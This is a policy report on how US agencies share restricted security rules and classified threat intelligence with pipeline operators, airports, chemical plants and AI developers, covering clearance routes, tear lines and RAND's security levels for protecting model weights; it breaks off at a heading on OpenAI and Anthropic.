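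The secrecy does more harm when an organisation has to choose what to fix first. A hospital that can replace a third of its devices next year would want to know whether the weakness is in factoring or in elliptic curves, which key sizes it threatens, and how much computing power an attack needs. The companies that received briefings may know some of this, but the hospital has only the six steps, which begin with listing everything it owns.

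## Restricted orders to private operators: pipelines and airports

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the agency in the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) that screens airline passengers, can issue orders that pipeline companies and airports must obey and must not show to outsiders. This differs from the NSA's advice on cryptography, since a hospital that doubts that advice can read all six steps and ignore them. TSA's orders are Sensitive Security Information by default.

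### Sensitive Security Information

This category covers information from security work whose release, in TSA's judgement, would invade somebody's privacy without good reason, reveal trade secrets or "be detrimental to the security of transportation". This threshold is much lower than the one for classification, which requires damage to national security. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Sensitive Security Information* (2023) lists fifteen kinds of material that qualify automatically, including security plans, threat reports and screeners' test scores, and lets TSA add others that fit. The list includes every security directive, any guidance about it, and details of measures that the government only recommends, so TSA can restrict voluntary advice as tightly as an order. TSA can also publish any of this material if it thinks publication would serve public safety or transport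 security.

As with other controlled unclassified information, readers need no clearance. They must belong to a group named in the regulation, such as airport and airline operators, their employees and contractors, or trade associations that have signed a non-disclosure agreement. They must also need the information to do, supervise or advise on security work that the government has approved or ordered. TSA may require a background check. Readers may store the information in a locked desk. The rules for Safeguards Information are stricter, and nuclear plants must keep it off networked computers.

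Anyone in these groups who discloses the material without permission faces a civil penalty, though the regulation doesn't give an amount, and DHS can order them to retrieve it. Federal employees can also lose their jobs. In 2003, soon after TSA warned air marshals of a hijacking plot, a marshal named Robert MacLean told a reporter that the agency was cancelling overnight missions from Las Vegas. TSA had sent out the news of the cancellations unmarked and labelled it Sensitive Security Information only later. It fired MacLean in 2006. The Supreme Court sided with him in 2015 because the whistleblower law protects disclosures of unclassified information unless a statute forbids them, and only a TSA regulation forbade this one.

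The regulation constrains outsiders less. When two travel bloggers published a leaked airline directive in December 2009, TSA subpoenaed them to find the source, then dropped the subpoenas within days.

### The Colonial attack and two directives

In May 2021 criminals infected the Colonial Pipeline Company's computers with ransomware, which locks up data until the victim pays. For a week, the company shut down 5,500 miles of pipeline serving the East Coast. Before the attack, TSA had offered pipeline operators only voluntary cybersecurity guidelines and had not tracked who followed them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026). After it, TSA used its power to issue directives without public notice or comment when it must act immediately. A directive lapses after 90 days unless a board of senior officials from several departments approves it.

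The first directive, whose text DHS shared, took effect on 28 May 2021 and covered about 100 pipeline owners and operators. They had to report cyber incidents to CISA within 12 hours, name a coordinator officials could reach at any hour, and compare their practices with TSA's guidelines within 30 days.

TSA issued the second directive on 19 July 2021, to take effect a week later. It required operators to take specified measures against attack, develop a contingency plan, and have a third party review their network design each year, according to DHS's *Ratification of Security Directives* (2022). The measures themselves were restricted. A DHS spokesperson said that only people with a need to know would receive the directive, according to Nextgov's *TSA's New Cybersecurity Rules for Pipelines to Be Kept on Need-to-Know Basis* (2021). Operators who disobeyed it risked civil penalties, according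 to a TSA statement in Kingsbury's *TSA issues second cybersecurity directive for pipeline companies*.

| Version | Date | Text | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021-01 | In force 28 May 2021 | Released | Reporting, a coordinator, a self-assessment |
| 2021-02 | In force 26 July 2021 | Restricted | Specified technical measures with deadlines |
| 2021-02B | Issued 17 December 2021 | Restricted | More flexibility in meeting the same measures |
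| 2021-02C | In force 27 July 2022 | Published | Outcomes in place of methods |
| 2021-02E | Issued 26 July 2024 | Published | Renewal with revisions |
| 2021-02F | In force 3 May 2025 | Published | Replaced 02E |

The board approved the second directive well within the 90 days, on 17 August according to DHS and on 4 August according to slides by a TSA official.

### The operators' complaints

On 24 August 2021, GPA Midstream (2021) and six other trade associations wrote to TSA's administrator that the directive's detail and deadlines could force operators to choose between complying and running their pipelines safely. TSA had published answers to administrative questions but not to many technical ones, although the deadlines were already running. Some operators were guessing whether the directive covered finance and personnel networks, which many companies run together with their pipeline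 systems.

An operator could propose an alternative to a required measure, but the associations did not know how TSA would judge proposals, how long that would take or what an operator could do if TSA refused. By October, many operators had asked for alternatives or more time because the requirements were so complex, according to *Pipeline Cyber Security Issues* (Gorton and Gaither, 2021).

The associations also objected that the administrator had told a Senate committee about further threat information that made the directive urgent, and that the affected companies had not received this information. Without the reasons for the order, operators could not tell whether a different measure would stop the same attack.

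Outsiders cannot easily judge these complaints. The letter calls the measures too prescriptive but does not describe any of them, presumably because that would have disclosed restricted information. A typical dispute concerns software updates. Suppose a rule gives every computer 30 days to install a security update. An office can update its computers overnight, but a computer that controls pumps may run continuously, and its maker may need to test the update first. An engineer who knew the actual rule could say whether it had this fault or whether the operators were exaggerating to avoid the expense.

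### Who could comment on the second directive

Gorton and Gaither write that, before issuing the directives, TSA consulted the pipeline safety regulator, the Energy Department, the Coast Guard and the energy regulator, then sent drafts to the pipeline trade associations and an industry working group. It took written comments and held conference calls. The associations acknowledged that TSA had adopted some of their suggestions.

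After the directive took effect, an operator could show it to its own engineers and to a supplier or consultant it had hired to help with compliance. Suppliers without such a contract, university engineers and independent security researchers could not read it. The maker of a control system used by many pipelines could advise its clients privately but could not publish a guide to meeting the rule with its equipment. For *New directive shows U.S. is taking pipeline cybersecurity requirements seriously*, Industrial Cyber assembled a panel of specialists to react to the directive, although DHS had deliberately left the new requirements out of its announcement.

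On the day TSA announced the second directive, Robert Lee, the head of the industrial security firm Dragos, described something close to the eventual solution. Testifying to a House panel, he praised the government for telling electricity companies what it required and why without dictating how they had to do it. A Microsoft lawyer at the same hearing wanted Congress to mandate well-known practices such as multifactor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides a password. Both views have merit, since some measures suit almost every company and others depend on the equipment. TSA's critics could not argue in public about which kind of measure the directive contained.

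Still, there is fairly little evidence that secrecy itself made the directive worse, because the directive was also rushed. TSA used its emergency power to skip public comment, and would have done so even if it had published the text. The associations thought an ordinary rulemaking would have solved many of the problems, but they accepted that TSA might need to restrict parts of a rule and said other forms of consultation could also work. TSA's record supports this last point, since it loosened the requirements in December 2021 after hearing from the industry, while the text was still restricted.

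Secrecy probably limited who could criticize the orders more than it prevented criticism. Operators could tell TSA which requirements were unworkable, but they had little reason to point out which were too weak. People who might have done so, such as researchers who break into control systems for a living, mostly had no access to the orders.

### The 2022 revision

TSA announced a rewritten directive on 21 July 2022, and it took effect six days later. TSA (2022) said the new version drew on "extensive input" from industry and other agencies and set "performance-based" measures, which require a result and let operators choose the method. Operators must identify their critical systems, separate them from other networks, control who can use them, and monitor them continuously. They must also install security updates according to risk instead of on one schedule for every machine.

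Each operator explains how it will achieve these results in an implementation plan for TSA's approval. Dragos' *How to Implement the Revised TSA Pipeline Security Directive* attributed the changes to a year of lessons from operators and other agencies. TSA had therefore fixed most of the content before the public could read it, so publication did not cause that improvement.

Publication allowed Dragos and other suppliers to explain the requirements to anyone, including pipeline companies that TSA had not designated as critical. The public can also follow later changes, because the revisions in TSA's *Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02E* (2024) are in bold type, according to its covering memo. The individual companies' plans, which would help an attacker far more, remain Sensitive Security Information.

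TSA could have chosen this arrangement sooner. In December 2021 its administrator published two cybersecurity directives for railways, judging that release would help public safety and transport security. Those directives were easier to release than a list of technical measures because they imposed general duties, much like the first pipeline directive.

An outside audit also corrected TSA's account of compliance. In October 2021 TSA reported full compliance with the first directive and "a high degree" with the second. According to HSToday, a DHS inspector general's audit published in September 2023 found that several critical operators had missed one or more requirements of the second directive and that TSA had not made sure operators complied on time. The auditors could read the restricted text even though it was not public.

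### The permanent rule

Directives are meant to be temporary, and on 7 November 2024 TSA proposed a permanent rule, *Enhancing Surface Cyber Risk Management* (2024), with public comments due by 5 February 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service, the rule would cover about 293 operators, 115 of them in the pipeline industry, and cost about $2.14 billion over ten years. Pipeline operators would need a TSA-approved security programme, a yearly evaluation and independent assessors, and would have to report cyber incidents within 24 hours.

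By June 2026 TSA had not finished the rule, and the research service thought President Trump's orders to reduce regulation could delay it further. TSA has kept renewing the directives and has issued more than twenty on pipeline and railway cybersecurity since 2021. Operators have now spent over five years under orders issued on the grounds that immediate action was needed. Anyone can read the current pipeline directive, but TSA can still revise it without asking for public comment.

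### Gilmore v. Gonzales

The legal objection to restricted orders is that it is unfair to bind people to rules they aren't allowed to read, because they can't check whether an official is applying the rules correctly or campaign to change them. A federal statute on public records partly reflects this objection. It protects people from rules that an agency should have published but did not, unless they had "actual and timely notice" of the terms.

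The best-known test of the objection came from John Gilmore, the programmer who had posted Ralph Merkle's cryptography paper in 1989. On 4 July 2002 he tried to fly from Oakland to the Washington area and refused to show identification. One airline employee guessed that the requirement was a federal aviation rule, another called it a government law, and a supervisor said it was the airline's own policy. Gilmore tried another airline in San Francisco the same day, where a security employee told him that the rule was in government directives that airline staff were not allowed to disclose. The employee said the directives changed as often as weekly, reached the airline orally and differed between airports.

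Gilmore sued, arguing among other things that a rule he could not read was too vague to satisfy due process. The government at first refused to confirm or deny that the rule existed. The appeals court ordered the government to submit the directive to the judges, who read it in private, without Gilmore or his lawyers.

*Gilmore v. Gonzales* (Paez, 2006) rejected the vagueness claim. The strict test for vague laws applies to criminal laws, and this rule carried no criminal penalty. A passenger who refused to comply couldn't board. Gilmore also had "actual notice" because staff and an airport sign had told him what to do. The judges had read the directive and found that it gave airline staff clear standards and applied to every passenger. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2007.

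The answer is reasonable for a passenger who has to show a card or accept a search, but it depends on staff describing the rule accurately. One United agent told Gilmore that he had to show identification, when in fact he could fly after a closer search. He learned of the alternative only because other employees mentioned it. A passenger who believed the first agent would have had notice of a stricter rule than the real one, with no text to check it against.

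The objection applies differently to pipeline companies, since they receive the directives that bind them. It also doesn't fully fit the unpublished AI framework, which companies are free to refuse. It is strongest when someone without access to a restricted rule is accused of breaking it. Under the regulation, TSA may, at its "sole discretion", show that person the information they need to prepare a defence. A court can still read the document, as the judges did in Gilmore's case, but without hearing the accused person's objections to its wording.

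### Airport orders since 2023

Airports and airlines are still receiving restricted cybersecurity orders. In 2023 TSA used an emergency procedure to amend the security programmes it requires them to follow. A notice in the Federal Register (2024) identifies the amendment, EA 23-01, as Sensitive Security Information.

On 20 January 2026, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected the Spokane airport operator's challenge to the 2023 requirements. According to Bloomberg Law's *TSA Defeats Spokane Airport Board's Cybersecurity Rule Challenge* (2026), the court held that Congress had given TSA authority over cybersecurity. The article also outlines the requirements, under which certain airports and airlines must have plans to prevent disruption of critical systems and must audit them every year. These general duties closely resemble the published pipeline rules, so restricting them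 now seems to protect little, though individual airports' plans may still need protection.

Tighter secrecy can also keep information from the agency that has to fix a problem. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reported that DHS raised a key finding from TSA's red-team tests, in which testers play the attacker, to Top Secret and limited it to 13 people. TSA could not see the resulting report, and auditors were still waiting for TSA to decide formally whether it agreed with their recommendations. Under the ordinary restricted category, TSA could have shared the finding with the staff responsible for repairs.

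### The chemical plant programme

Congress and DHS had already created a public rule for chemical plants that relied on private plans. The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, which began in 2007, applied to sites holding dangerous amounts of any of about 300 listed chemicals. The list was public, so a plant's owner could work out whether to report to DHS. The department then decided which sites were high-risk and placed each in one of four tiers.

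High-risk sites had to meet 18 published performance standards, covering areas such as perimeter security, theft prevention, computer security and staff background checks. A plant might meet the perimeter standard with a wall, or with fences, cameras and guards. Congress barred the department from rejecting a site's plan just because it included or lacked a particular measure, so inspectors had to judge whether the plan worked as a whole.

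The vulnerability assessments and site plans were Chemical-terrorism Vulnerability Information, a restricted but unclassified category. People needed a reason for access and a short course in handling the information before they could see it. Congress required courts to treat it as if it were classified in enforcement cases. Neighbours of a plant could therefore read the standards but could not find out how well the plant met them. That was a loss to people who might have to flee a chlorine leak, though a plan showing guard positions and shift changes would have been useful to a thief.

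A small business can overlook the requirements even though they are public. In 2013 a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, exploded and killed 15 people. It had held enough ammonium nitrate to fall under the reporting rule but had never reported to DHS, so DHS did not know to inspect it. The explosion was not proven to be an attack.

Congress let the programme's authority lapse on 28 July 2023. CISA, which ran it, could no longer inspect the roughly 3,200 high-risk sites, check their staff against the terrorist watch list or require plants to report their chemicals. Plants could still download the 18 standards and follow them voluntarily, but they had no replacement for the watch-list checks because employers can't search the restricted list.

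## How classified guidance reaches private companies

TSA could send its restricted directives to about a hundred pipeline companies at once because reading them didn't require a clearance. The NSA could not send a classified annex to AI developers that way. Agencies have six main ways to share classified material, or information derived from it, with private companies, and the most detailed methods reach the fewest people.

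| Route | What it carries | Who may receive it | What they may do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full clearance and cleared site | Classified documents | Cleared staff of a sponsored company | Read it, discuss it with cleared colleagues, and keep it if the site has approved storage |
| Infrastructure clearance | Briefings, usually up to Secret | Staff whom an official nominates | Read or hear it on government premises |
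| One-day read-in | A single briefing | Invited executives | Act on it without explaining why |
| Defence sharing programme | Threat reports, some classified | Defence contractors | Protect their own networks |
| Filtering service | Secret indicators of attack | The service provider only | The customer gets the protection but not the indicators |
| Tear line | A rewritten, less sensitive version | Whoever the new marking allows | Whatever the new marking allows |

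### Full clearances

Once the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency accepts a sponsor's request to clear a company, the company has 20 days to file its papers, according to National Law Review's *Facility Clearances 101*. The papers include a chart of who owns and controls the company, a security agreement with the government, a form on foreign interests and a list of key managers. The agency also examines parent companies and private equity backers. It oversees roughly 12,500 cleared sites.

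A clearance does not necessarily let a site hold classified documents. Staff of a "non-possessing" company have to read them at a government office or a customer's site, which is inconvenient when they need the instructions to rebuild their own data centre.

Individual clearances are slow. In the first quarter of fiscal 2026, industry's Top Secret cases took 227 days and its Secret cases 156, counting only the fastest 90 per cent, according to ClearanceJobs' *How long does it take to get a clearance* (2026). The government's goal for a first Top Secret clearance is 114 days, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Security Clearances Don’t Determine Whom a President Can Trust*. GAO found that average waits for these clearances lengthened between fiscal 2022 and 2025.

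Actual waits may be even longer. GAO checked the timeliness data reported by seven agencies and found that 86 per cent of it was inaccurate, a third by 20 per cent or more. According to GAO, much of what Congress and the public were told from 2020 to 2024 understated the wait. The industry figures may be more accurate, but they are not precise enough for planning a project to the week.

The clearance agency says AI is cutting background checks from "months to hours," according to a June report by DiMolfetta (2026), *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*. An agency official described AI making "little tiny decisions" that a human then reviews. This could shorten the wait a lot, or it could speed up one step of a case that then sits in another queue.

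In the meantime, many applicants can work on an interim clearance, which the agency grants after an initial review of their forms and fingerprints. President Trump took a similar step in January 2025, allowing incoming White House staff interim Top Secret access for up to six months.

### Foreign owners and staff who are not citizens

Foreign investment does not automatically rule out a facility clearance. The form on foreign interests asks, among other things, whether foreigners own 5 per cent or more of any class of the company's shares, and whether the company earns 5 per cent of its revenue from one foreign customer or 30 per cent from all foreign customers combined. An AI company with many subscribers abroad could easily pass the 30 per cent threshold.

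The safeguards required of a company with foreign owners depend on how much control those owners have. If a foreign shareholder cannot appoint a director, a board resolution barring it from classified matters is usually enough. If foreign owners control the company, they may have to transfer their voting rights to cleared American trustees or proxies. A less restrictive arrangement lets the owners keep representation on the board, but the company then needs special approval to see Top Secret or cryptographic material.

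The rules for individuals are stricter. Only US citizens can get an ordinary clearance, so an engineer with a green card who has lived in the US for fifteen years is ineligible. An agency may give a non-citizen a "limited access authorization" if they have rare skills that a specific government contract urgently needs and no suitable citizen is available. This authorization covers nothing above Secret and excludes intelligence information, which would make up most of an annex on foreign spies.

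### Infrastructure clearances and one-day read-ins

DHS sponsors clearances for people who run critical infrastructure but have no classified contract. A government official nominates them, and they normally read classified material at a government office, so their employer does not need a cleared site. The clearances are usually at the Secret level, and access to anything higher is decided case by case.

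AI developers do not clearly qualify as critical infrastructure, because AI is not one of the 16 sectors the government recognises. In CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (2026), former DHS official Matt Hayden expected frontier models to be covered eventually, either in a new sector or in an existing one such as information technology. Designated sectors receive real-time threat intelligence, often free. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants CISA to lead a new AI sector, but Hayden predicted that agencies would fight over who leads it.

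In a one-day read-in, officials let someone without a clearance hear a particular briefing once that person signs a nondisclosure agreement. This is the quickest way to share classified information with an executive, but probably the hardest for the company to act on.

In 2016, when Russian government hackers were probing state election systems, the FBI and DHS sent states unclassified alerts listing suspicious internet addresses. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in 2019 that technicians could act on the addresses, but that the alerts gave states no clear reason to take them more seriously than other alerts. They also often went to the wrong people.

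In February 2018 federal officials held one-day read-ins for election officials from all 50 states because clearances were coming so slowly. A month later, the Secretary of Homeland Security told senators that only about 20 of some 150 state officials had a full clearance. Attendees could hear why the threat was serious, but they could not repeat the classified part to the county clerks and suppliers who ran the equipment. The states had needed the addresses for their technicians and also a reason for the technicians' bosses to give them the time.

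### The Aurora generator flaw

The electricity industry had a worse experience because the fix was hard to describe without revealing what was secret. In March 2007, engineers at the Idaho National Laboratory destroyed a large diesel generator by sending commands to its protective equipment. A generator has to turn in step with the grid. The engineers repeatedly opened the circuit breaker between the two, let the generator drift briefly out of step, and closed the breaker again. Each time, the grid jerked the generator back into step, and within minutes it was smoking and ruined.

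NERC, the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, sent utilities an advisory that June. Officials kept much of the engineering detail classified or restricted, but in September CNN broadcast film of the generator shaking. Attackers could see that the method worked and could learn why from any power engineering textbook. Utility engineers still lacked the details they needed to decide which breakers were exposed and how to set the relays that control them. Joe Weiss, a control systems engineer, complained about this for years.

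In October 2010, more than three years after the test, NERC issued a fuller alert because more of the detail was available, and told utilities to report their progress. In 2014 DHS mistakenly released about 840 pages on the project to someone who had asked about an unrelated hacking campaign against Google, also called Aurora. No similar attack on an American generator is publicly known, which suggests that the details were less dangerous than officials had feared, although such attacks are difficult anyway.

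### The defence programme and the filtering services

The Pentagon has shared cyber threat reports with its contractors since 2007. Companies that join the programme sign an agreement, receive the reports and tell the Pentagon about intrusions into their own networks. Until 2024 a company needed a facility clearance to join. The Pentagon then opened the programme to contractors whose systems handle its controlled unclassified information, so tens of thousands more could apply. Companies without clearances receive only the unclassified reports.

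A member may share the government's reports, even unclassified ones, only with staff who need them and are US citizens, unless the Pentagon agrees to an exception. A company that runs its night-time security desk from Dublin or Bangalore would have to ask for an exception.

Filtering services protect a company without giving it classified information. The government gives secret indicators, such as the address of a server that a foreign service uses, to a cleared internet provider, which then blocks matching traffic for its customers. A customer may learn that the provider blocked something, but not how the provider identified it. The customer's employees don't need clearances, and the service protects foreign engineers as well as American ones.

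The results have been modest. The Pentagon tried the idea with a group of defence companies in 2011. Carnegie Mellon University evaluated the trial and found 52 cases of malicious activity, only two of which were detected using NSA data that the companies did not already have. DHS took over the service and opened it to critical infrastructure in 2013. In 2014, its inspector general found that about 40 organisations had joined and only two internet providers were supplying it.

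Two detections could still have been worthwhile if they were serious. But large defence contractors and the leading AI companies already have good commercial intelligence, so a smaller company would probably gain more. A filter at the edge of the network also does not stop an employee from copying model weights onto a disk.

Electric utilities use a version that works in the other direction. Sensors at the utilities send traffic data to government-backed analysts, who compare it with classified intelligence and send back what they can share. The utilities don't need access to the classified intelligence, but they have to let the analysts see their traffic.

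### Tear lines and the Salt Typhoon intrusions

After Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group, broke into American telephone companies, the White House called in telecom executives in November 2024 to share intelligence. It also gave the companies guidance on how to hunt for the intruders in their own networks. In late December a White House official said that a ninth victim had been identified after the companies received the guidance.

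This is only one case, but it is a good argument for telling technicians what to look for. An executive who learns in a classified briefing that China is inside the industry's networks still needs technicians to check thousands of routers. The hunting guidance could go to those technicians without revealing how the government had found out about the group.

The companies have since organised more of their own information sharing. In May 2026 AT&T, Verizon, T-Mobile and five others announced a new centre for exchanging threat information. ExecutiveBiz's *AT&T, Seven Others Establish C2 ISAC Cyber Group* says they founded it to overcome blind spots in each company's defences. Companies can tell each other what they see on their own networks without needing permission to declassify it.

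### What auditors and recipients found

Sharing unclassified information avoids the delays of clearance but has its own problems. Since 2016, DHS has run an automated service that passes indicators between the government and companies. The DHS inspector general reported in 2020 that participants often got too little context to decide what to do, for example an internet address with no explanation of why it was suspicious. In 2024 the inspector general reported that the number of indicators shared had fallen by more than 90 per cent between 2020 and 2022. One large federal contributor had stopped sending them because of security concerns.

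One good description of how an intruder behaves is more useful than a million stale addresses, so the quantity matters less than it seems. The complaint about context is more serious because officials usually classify the context. Who uses an address, what they are after and how sure the analysts are can all help identify a source. The inspectors general who review sharing under the 2015 law have also named classification as a barrier.

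There are also fewer people to do the sharing now. Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence. He told Roll Call that CISA was sending fewer alerts, and blamed cuts in staff and money (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). He had earlier told Axios that the agency lacked "the bench strength" to advise policymakers (*Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*, 2026).

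### The access permits of the 1950s

The government once had a much simpler way of giving companies access to classified information. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed private companies to own reactors, but most of the information needed to build one was Restricted Data. In 1955 the Atomic Energy Commission began issuing access permits to companies that could show a use for the data in their own trade or profession, even if they had no government contract.

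The permits came in two levels. Staff who needed only Confidential data went through a fairly light check, and those who needed Secret data went through a full investigation. Hundreds of firms got permits. Over the next few years the commission declassified most of the information on civilian power reactors, which made many of the permits unnecessary.

Today, a facility clearance requires a government need, whereas a company could get an access permit for its own commercial purposes. Section 6601 would be easier to carry out if the NSA could issue similar permits to AI developers for a limited set of documents. The commission had an advantage, though, because it wanted a civilian reactor industry and already had the knowledge that industry lacked. AI companies already know most of the engineering, and the NSA would mainly contribute intelligence about attackers, which is harder to share.

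### Sixty engineers and one secret fix

Suppose an AI developer has 60 engineers who must change the system that stores its model weights, because a classified annex describes how a foreign intelligence service gets into such systems. None of the engineers has a clearance, and 24 are not US citizens. The company already has a facility clearance and a sponsor, which is a favorable assumption. The 36 citizens apply for clearances on 4 January 2027, and their applications take the latest published processing times.

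| Date | What arrives | Who can use it | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 January | One-day read-in | 3 managers | Approve the money and ask for a version they can pass on |
| 11 January | Tear line, if an agency requests one and gets it in seven days | All 60 | Start changing the system |
| February or March | Interim Secret clearances | Some of the 36 | Read a Secret annex and check the work against it |
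| 9 June | Average date for full Secret clearances | Many of the 36 | The same, with fewer limits |
| 19 August | Average date for full Top Secret clearances | Many of the 36 | Read Top Secret parts, if they need to know |

The dates for full clearances are averages for the fastest 90 per cent of cases, or about 32 of the 36 engineers. The other four or so could wait much longer. The last three rows exclude the 24 non-citizens, so without a tear line the company can use at most 60 per cent of its team, however long it waits.

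Even those 36 could not do the job normally if the setting they have to change is itself classified. Typing it into the company's ordinary source code would put classified information on an unapproved network where 24 ineligible colleagues can read it. They would need to write the change on a separate classified system, and then could not install it on the real one. So an agency that wants the change made has to release the instruction, though it can keep the reason secret.

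The practical order is to brief a few managers on the classified information, release the instruction to everyone, and then have cleared engineers check that the fix would stop the real attack. The last step matters because intelligence analysts usually write the tear line, the version cleared for wider release, and may not notice that they have cut a detail the engineers needed. Most of the advantage would disappear if an agency took three months over the tear line instead of a week.

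### Vetting, and the export letter of June 2026

A second problem is whether AI developers' foreign staff may work on the models at all. The Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic required a licence to release Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 to any foreign person, including one inside the United States. Homeland Security Newswire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* reports that the company could not screen users by nationality, so it suspended access worldwide, which also cut off its own foreign employees. The settlement that ended the controls covered only those two models.

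Export rules and clearance rules treat green-card holders differently. Under the export rules, they are not foreign persons. If 14 of the 24 non-citizens in the example had green cards, a letter like the one in June would bar only the other ten engineers from using the model, but the clearance rules would bar all 24 from reading the annex.

The article argues for a published framework that vets foreign staff according to the risk of their role. According to the article, officials had earlier floated barring foreign employees at American laboratories from frontier models, until the industry pushed back. The article also notes that someone who tests an unreleased model for dangerous chemical or hacking knowledge may see controlled information in the answers, even if the model is not controlled.

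The government's offer of vetting help under NSPM-11 could be useful to companies. If officials checked an engineer against intelligence files and found nothing, her employer would have a better reason to keep her on sensitive work, though she would not receive a clearance. ClearanceJobs has argued that a secure AI programme is impossible without "cleared, vetted professionals", but vetting and clearance are different qualifications. A company needs trustworthy people near its model weights, and most of them can do their jobs without reading classified documents.

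### The AI threat-sharing centre

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center. Similar centres already pool threat reports for industries such as banking, water and health care. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said the plan for the centre was still "a pre-decisional memo", according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). He said he knew of no launch date and that the government did not want to duplicate what companies already had. No opening has been announced since.

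It is also unclear whether the centre would help the companies that build frontier models. The plan describes sharing "across U.S. critical infrastructure sectors". Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, interpret this as covering industries that use AI but not its developers. They propose including the developers, data centre operators and agencies such as the NSA and FBI. The agencies would supply profiles of attackers, warnings of ongoing operations and unpublished software flaws, and the companies would supply incident reports and details of new attacks.

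Banerjee and Aarne also want government teams to stage attacks on developers. The results would be classified, but all the participating companies would receive anonymised lessons, so the tear line would be part of the exercise from the start. The findings would come from the companies' own systems, so there would be no foreign source to protect. However, there are so few frontier developers that any engineer who knows the industry could probably guess whose data centre had an unusual flaw.

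The government has moved faster on sharing information about software flaws. Gold Eagle, which the White House launched on 14 July 2026 under Executive Order 14409, collects flaws that AI models find, checks them, removes duplicates and passes them to the software's makers. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* says the program uses an existing disclosure platform at Carnegie Mellon. Participation is voluntary. At the launch, the administration had not said which agency would run the program from day to day or how the program would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

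Gold Eagle uses AI developers mainly as a source of findings about other people's software, so a developer that wants to know who is trying to steal its weights needs another source. In July, Hersman (2026) proposed an AI threat fusion centre in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*. In November, the White House AI task force discussed national standards for how developers report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Geller (2026) reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that CISA, the agency with the most experience of such sharing, was missing from public discussions of the task force, and that experts said the group could stumble without it.

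CISA has rebuilt the councils in which officials and infrastructure companies meet privately. DHS abolished the previous framework for these councils in March 2025, and CISA formed its replacement, ANCHOR-CI, in July 2026 with authorization for two years, according to Edwards (2026), in *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*. AI developers have no council of their own because AI is not a designated critical infrastructure sector.

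### The 2015 sharing law

Most of these plans depend on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It protects companies from lawsuits, including antitrust claims, when they share signs of a cyber attack with the government or each other. It also protects some network monitoring that might otherwise break wiretapping law, and requires agencies to set up ways to share classified indicators with cleared recipients.

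The law's ten-year term ended on 30 September 2025. It lapsed during that autumn's government shutdown, and Congress revived it until 30 January 2026. After another brief lapse, Congress extended it to 30 September and then to 11 December, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The defence bill passed by the House would renew it through 2035 and add definitions for AI, but in July the Senate failed to open debate on its own version.

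Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, has blocked a long renewal of the cyber information sharing law. He wants a largely unrelated amendment to stop officials from pressing social media companies to remove speech. Industry groups say the uncertainty endangers Gold Eagle, which the administration has said relies on the law's protections, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026).

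So far the damage seems limited. Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing, though the uncertainty may have put off new participants. This makes sense because companies that already share can rely on existing contracts and habits. Frontier AI developers are mostly newcomers and compete directly with each other, so protection from antitrust claims matters more to them than to water utilities in different states.

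People also disagree about whether the law covers the attacks that concern AI developers most. Daniel thinks its definitions could be read to cover much of what AI needs, but would "absolutely" add distillation. Banerjee and Aarne doubt that antitrust protection extends to sharing details of poisoned training data, and want DHS to say explicitly that it does. Two companies that shared information about suspicious customers would to some extent be comparing customer lists, and a cautious lawyer might well tell them to wait.

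The current extension expires with the government's funding on 11 December. At the start of the month, Congress was discussing another temporary measure but had not agreed on one, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, so Paul will lose the chairmanship. Maggie Hassan, the second most senior Democrat on his committee, has co-sponsored a plain ten-year renewal.

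## What a private developer gains and gives up

An AI developer can do a great deal to protect its models without classified help, so it first needs to know where the open guidance ends. Most of the detailed open guidance comes from RAND rather than the government. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur et al., 2024) divides attackers into five classes by skill, staff, time and money, and describes a level of security intended to stop each class.

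| Security level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, a few days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal gang or an insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state's hackers on a standard operation | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
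| 5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

A company at level 3 can probably hold off ten experienced hackers for several months, but it may well lose its weights to a foreign service that assigns a hundred people for a year. Irregular, a security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the 2024 report, says in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*, that the report covers 38 routes of attack, from stolen passwords to bribed employees. Nevo and colleagues proposed defences for every level but expected the top level to need help from national security agencies.

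Those defences were benchmarks, too general for an engineer to work through one by one. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) gave more specific guidance for defending against organised crime and insiders. Its 262 controls address 31 of the more feasible routes of attack and are adapted from a NIST catalogue that federal agencies use for their own systems. RAND designed them for a company to put in place within six to 12 months. Because the text is public, a developer's suppliers and auditors can work from the same list.

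RAND has also published open guidance on protecting training methods, which an employee can memorize. RAND describes 44 ways to attack these "algorithmic insights" and considers the insights harder to protect than weights because the knowledge is spread among many people and documents. It adds that frontier developers may already take many of the measures needed at the lower levels.

### How well OpenAI and Anthropic are protected

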